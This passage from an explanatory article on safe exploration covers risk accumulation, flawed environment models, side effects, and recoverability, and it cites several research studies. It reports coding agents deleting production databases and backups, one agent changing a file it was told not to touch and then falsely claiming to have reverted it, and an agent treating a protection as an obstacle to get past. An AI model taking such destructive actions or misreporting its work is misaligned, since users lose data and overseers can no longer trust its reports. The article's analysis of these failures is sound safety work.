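| Roll-outs and simulators | Traps are about as likely as in reality | The agent learns a dangerous policy |
| Manual resets | Somebody can repair every failure | The first irreparable failure ends the run |
| Learned resets | New dangers resemble earlier ones | The agent gets stuck and needs a manual reset |
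| Safe policy or known constraint | It still holds where the agent operates | The agent causes harm while following its rules |

A safe but mediocre mentor does little damage. Plaut and colleagues' agent may then earn no more reward than the mentor, while Kosoy's can still approach the best policy if the mentor sometimes takes the best action. An unsafe mentor is a much greater problem. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to build a high-stakes application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

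Even a rare slip by the adviser can mislead Kosoy's agent. Suppose the adviser in the two-action example takes the risky action by mistake once in a thousand steps. The first time, there is a 99% chance that the action gives a reward of 2 without harm. A sane adviser would never take the risky action if it could lead to a trap, so the agent rules out every hypothesis in which it can. If the list also contains a hypothesis in which the risky action is harmless and always gives a reward of 2, the agent will soon take that action on every step. The adviser alone would have lasted 100,000 steps on average before falling into the trap, but the agent lasts about 100.

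## Where do these guarantees break in real environments?

These guarantees hold in a mathematical model, and a real environment can differ from that model in several ways at once. Some of the evidence comes from simulated robots, but most of the recent incidents involve software agents, which are language models that run commands and operate other programs for a user.

### Small risks add up

Suppose that each decision carries a one-in-a-million chance of ruin. Over a million decisions, the chance of ruin is

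1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

If a thousand agents make a thousand decisions each, the chance that at least one comes to ruin is the same 63%. Moldovan and Abbeel's condition allows some risk in each plan, and these risks add up in the same way. With δ at 0.98, an agent may have a more than even chance of being stranded after 35 plans.

If p₁, p₂ and so on are the risks of ruin at each step, the probability of surviving forever is (1−p₁)(1−p₂)(1−p₃)…, which for small risks is about exp(−(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …)). This probability is above zero only if the risks have a finite sum. Risks of 0.01/t² at step t add up to about 0.016, so the agent has a 98% chance of surviving forever. Risks of 0.01/t have an infinite sum, so ruin is eventually certain, but the agent still has an 87% chance of surviving a million steps, and its chance of survival falls below one half only after about 10³⁰ steps.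 For a machine with a planned working life, the total risk over that life is more useful to know than the probability of surviving forever.

These calculations also assume that each decision carries a new, independent risk. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that a certain bridge can't carry a robot at all, crossing it a million times is no more dangerous than crossing it once.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) searched 16,586 problem reports about widely used coding models and confirmed 547 safety failures. It rated 326 of these as high or critical severity, and 170 involved lost data. None of the failures required an attacker. They all happened during ordinary work, mostly bug fixing and system setup. These figures don't give a failure rate, because nobody counted the tasks that went well or the failures that users never reported.

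### When the real worst case is not on the list

A robust agent is protected only if its uncertainty set contains the true model or a worse one. In the two-action example at γ = 0.999, suppose the designer confidently limits the set to trap probabilities of at most 0.05%. Even under the worst model in this set, the risky policy is worth about 1,333 points, compared with 1,000 for the careful one, so the agent chooses it. If the true probability is 1%, the risky policy is worth only about 180 points, even though the agent calculated correctly for every model in the set. A Bayesian agent has the same problem if its prior gives the true environment zero probability, because no evidence can raise that probability.

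On 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost an online course platform because of a wrong picture of the environment. *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) describes how he was setting up a new website with Claude Code, a coding agent, and Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud servers and databases. Terraform uses a "state file" to record what exists, and that file was still on Grigorev's old computer.

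1. Without the file, Terraform treated the account as empty and started to create infrastructure that already existed.
2. Grigorev stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied an archive with the old state file to the new computer.
3. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with one that described the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
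4. The agent announced that it would be "cleaner and simpler" to remove the duplicates through Terraform, and ran a command that destroys everything in the state file.

The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and every backup Grigorev could see. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to "a small setup mistake on a new laptop". Grigorev had watched the agent propose the command and thought its reasoning was logical. Greater risk aversion would not have helped at that point if losing the live database was not one of the outcomes being considered.

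Two months later, PocketOS, a small software company, lost its database and backups in nine seconds. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* (2026), the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted them with a single call to the cloud provider Railway. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) reports that the agent guessed how Railway's storage volumes behave across environments without checking. A mistake that should have stayed in the company's test environment reached the live one.

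### A way back can close

Methods such as SafeMDP assume that a proven return route stays passable. Suppose a rover that can climb slopes of up to 5 degrees enters a crater whose only exit is a 5-degree slope. If a motor then weakens and the limit drops to 4 degrees, the rover cannot get out, even though the calculation made before the trip gave a high probability of return.

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured how safety changes when an environment changes during learning. In two of their simulations, a running robot had to stay below a speed limit while it lost and regained legs every million steps. In the third, a robot arm had to close a tap, press a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. The task changed every two million steps while the safety rule stayed the same.

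An agent trained with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a standard method for constrained MDPs, tipped the mug much more when the task changed from the tap to the button. Violations jumped again when the button task returned later in the sequence, apparently because the agent had forgotten both how to do the task and how to be safe.

Coursey and colleagues' own method, Safe EWC, subtracts five times the cost from the reward and penalises changes to the parts of the neural network that mattered most for earlier tasks. It avoided the jump in violations but completed far fewer tasks. The total cost in the table is the sum of the mug's tilt, in degrees, over a task's training.

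| Method | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, which ignores costs | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12% | 55,758 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,014 |
| CPPO-PID, a variant of PPO-Lagrangian | 1% | 18,057 |

The costs varied greatly between tasks and between the five training runs, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Safe EWC did better with the running robots, where it had the lowest cost of all the methods and earned about as much reward as the other safe methods.

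The test was lenient. The agents knew when each change happened, and the safety rule was soft, so a tipped mug didn't end the attempt. Coursey and colleagues expect gradual changes to be easier to adapt to but harder to detect.

An environment can also seem to change when it doesn't. Baumann and colleagues cite the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the environment is too complex for the agent to model. For instance, an agent that doesn't model tides will find that a beach path sometimes closes for no apparent reason.

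### Home again, with the damage left behind

Suppose a delivery robot's state consists of its position and its battery charge. The robot knocks down a pedestrian, drives back to its dock and recharges. It is then back in its starting state, so a policy that always returns it there meets Moldovan and Abbeel's condition even at δ = 1. The environment may well be ergodic when it is described only by position and charge.

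A robot can also have damage that its state description omits. Kushwaha and colleagues note that exceeding a robot's torque limit even once can irreversibly damage its hardware. If the state contains only joint angles, an arm with a cracked gear can still return to its resting position.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) reports the same pattern in software agents. In a simulated travel service, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some agents cancel the flight before discovering that no suitable seat exists. They report that the rebooking failed and are ready for their next task, but the user is left without a flight.

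Designers can add the pedestrian, the gear and the reservation to the state, but they can't simply require the agent to restore everything, because a delivery robot is supposed to leave the parcel in a new place. Someone has to decide which changes count as damage, and the mathematics of returning home doesn't help with that decision. Kushwaha and colleagues mention two test suites, AI Safety Gridworlds and SafeLife, that check whether agents avoid unwanted side effects.

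### Harm that the reward does not register

Risk-averse objectives are calculated from the rewards the agent records. Suppose one action is harmless and always earns 1 point, while another injures a bystander half the time and always earns 1.01. The harmful action scores 1.01 and the harmless one scores 1 on the average, the worst case, the CVaR at every α and the entropic risk at every β, so an agent maximizing any of them would choose the harmful action. A separate cost signal would solve the problem only if the designer had thought to include injuries to bystanders.

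Al Hasan and Biswas describe a real case of unrecorded harm. A developer told Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a small development dataset. The agent chose a $375-a-month database, duplicated other services and gave no warning. The task looked complete, but six months later the developer received a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30.

The record can also be false. In September 2025, a developer told a coding agent to add new code without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system would no longer start. The agent then reported that it had undone the change when it had not. An automated training process might base reward partly on the agent's reports of success, in which case this episode would count as a success.

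Standard tests have a similar gap. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, criticises several benchmarks for accepting a payment, a deletion or an outside message as correct if it satisfies the task. The score does not change if the information behind the action later turns out to be stale, or if nobody can trace the effect back and repair it.

### Exploration or ordinary error?

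An agent explores when it takes an action partly to find out what the action does. Coursey and colleagues' robots explored in this sense by varying their movements and adjusting their policies to the results, and they incurred costs in doing so.

The agents that deleted the databases of Grigorev and PocketOS ran destructive commands to finish a task, not to explore, and were wrong about the effects. These were ordinary errors, as were the cancelled flights and the $2,400 bill. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026) describes another such error, in which the agent also deleted a year of lecture notes.

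A guarantee about exploration may not cover such errors. Most of the methods in the earlier sections decide when an agent may try something unfamiliar, but an agent that mistakes a live database for a duplicate sees nothing unfamiliar. The incidents are still relevant to safe exploration because an exploring agent with the same wrong model would face the same danger.

People also blame agents for losses the agents didn't cause. In October 2026 a story spread that AI had deleted a season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige* shortly before its premiere. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that the broadcaster TV4 attributed the loss to human error and a failed backup. The producers had to edit the season again, which delayed the premiere until 2027.

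### Do agents notice what they cannot undo?

Liu and colleagues tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair. The other differs in one detail, such as a missing parameter, a failed tool or contradictory evidence, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent scores on a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

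The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. The ability to hold back was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks, so more capable models may not automatically be more careful. However, about half of the pairs involved only requests for information, and many changes to a software system are reversible, so the score reflects general judgement about when to act more than recognition of irreversible actions.

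Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, tested that recognition more directly and with newer models. In 60 small puzzle worlds, an agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read stays true, so if it reads the wrong record, it can no longer change the fact it needed to change. The setting is artificial, but a download link that works only once has a similar property. Reading to gather information is also closer to exploration than the database deletions were, although the models were not being trained.

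Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the much older GPT-4o-mini read the trap record in a quarter to three quarters of episodes, while DeepSeek Flash rarely did. The two Claude models and GPT-6 Luna played optimally when reading had no lasting effect, so the puzzle was not too hard for them. A one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of their mistakes, and repeating it on every record prevented most of them. These models could work out what a record would lock, but did so reliably only when reminded each time.

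An agent can also routinely look for its own mistakes. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a wrong action often passes every check meant to confirm it is right. Before each action that would change something, the agent predicts the intended effect, lists specific ways the action could be wrong, and tests each one. It acts only if it has ruled out all of them. The method outperformed stronger baselines that could reason at length or see worked examples.

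With this method, the agent in Grigorev's case might have checked which database the state file listed before destroying anything. But the method can test only for dangers the agent identifies. The tests also rely on observations and actions that change nothing, but in Zhang's worlds even reading a record can do permanent damage.

### Building a way back

Engineers can make part of an environment recoverable, as Railway did with the deletion of storage volumes. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a deletion through its API, the interface for other programs, took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support site, an employee explained this difference to a customer whose volume had disappeared on 13 April 2026, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. In MDP terms, deleting a volume through the API led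 to a trap, a state with no exit, while deleting the same kind of data through the website led to a state that still had one.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account of the PocketOS case. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. This changed the environment for every agent that uses Railway without changing any agent, so in this sense ergodicity is partly a design choice. Abdelwahab's rule is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

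Railway also lets users collect changes and review them before they take effect, and separate test environments from live ones. Its access tokens, the digital keys that programs use, can cover a single project or a whole account. The token that the PocketOS agent found on the user's computer covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process made it easy to create a token with more access than the work required.

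Grigorev added several protections after the deletion:

- Backups now exist outside Terraform's control, so that destroying the infrastructure doesn't delete them too.
- Every night a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to check that it works.
- Both Terraform and Amazon's cloud refuse to delete the database unless someone first switches off the protection.
- The state file is stored online instead of on one computer.
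- Agents no longer run Terraform commands. Grigorev reviews every plan and carries out every destructive step by hand.

### What the safeguards leave exposed

If two copies each have a 1% chance of loss, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000 only if they fail independently. PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the command that deleted Grigorev's database also deleted its automatic snapshots. Both recovered their data because the cloud provider had another copy that the agent hadn't destroyed. Amazon took 24 hours to restore Grigorev's database, and the course platform was offline in the meantime. Even an independent backup can't restore work done after it was made. If a backup is made at 2 a.m. and the deletion happens at 11 p.m., up to 21 hours of work is lost.

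An undo window helps only if someone notices the mistake before it closes. Grigorev saw within minutes that the platform was down, so a 48-hour window would have been enough, but the developer with the $2,400 bill would have needed a six-month window.

Human review has a similar limit, because the reviewer may misunderstand the situation in the same way as the agent, as Grigorev did. Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do but do not prevent mistakes within those permissions. If a command can switch off a protection, that protection slows an agent down but might not stop one that treats it as an obstacle to its task.

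A sandbox, a closed copy of the environment where mistakes do no lasting harm, protects the agent's surroundings during training and testing. Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will still meet unfamiliar situations once they leave the sandbox, and that models often behave unpredictably in those situations.

Recoverability can also encourage risk. Suppose the two-action example includes a backup that immediately frees the agent after 99% of its falls. The chance that a risky action traps the agent for good drops from 1% to 0.01%. At γ = 0.999, the risky policy is then worth about 1,800 points and the careful one still 1,000, so an informed agent that maximises average return switches to the risky action. It lasts 10,000 steps on average before it is trapped for good. Without the backup, it would always have chosen the careful action. People can react in the same way,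 and Grigorev admits relying too much on backups that nobody had fully tested.

Some actions have effects outside the system. Restoring a database doesn't recall a sent message or make a leaked password secret again, and 101 of the failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed involved security breaches. No command can undo a pedestrian's injury or a crack in a gear either. Engineers working with physical machines therefore rely more on safety filters that block harmful actions beforehand, but these filters can enforce only the limits that somebody has specified.
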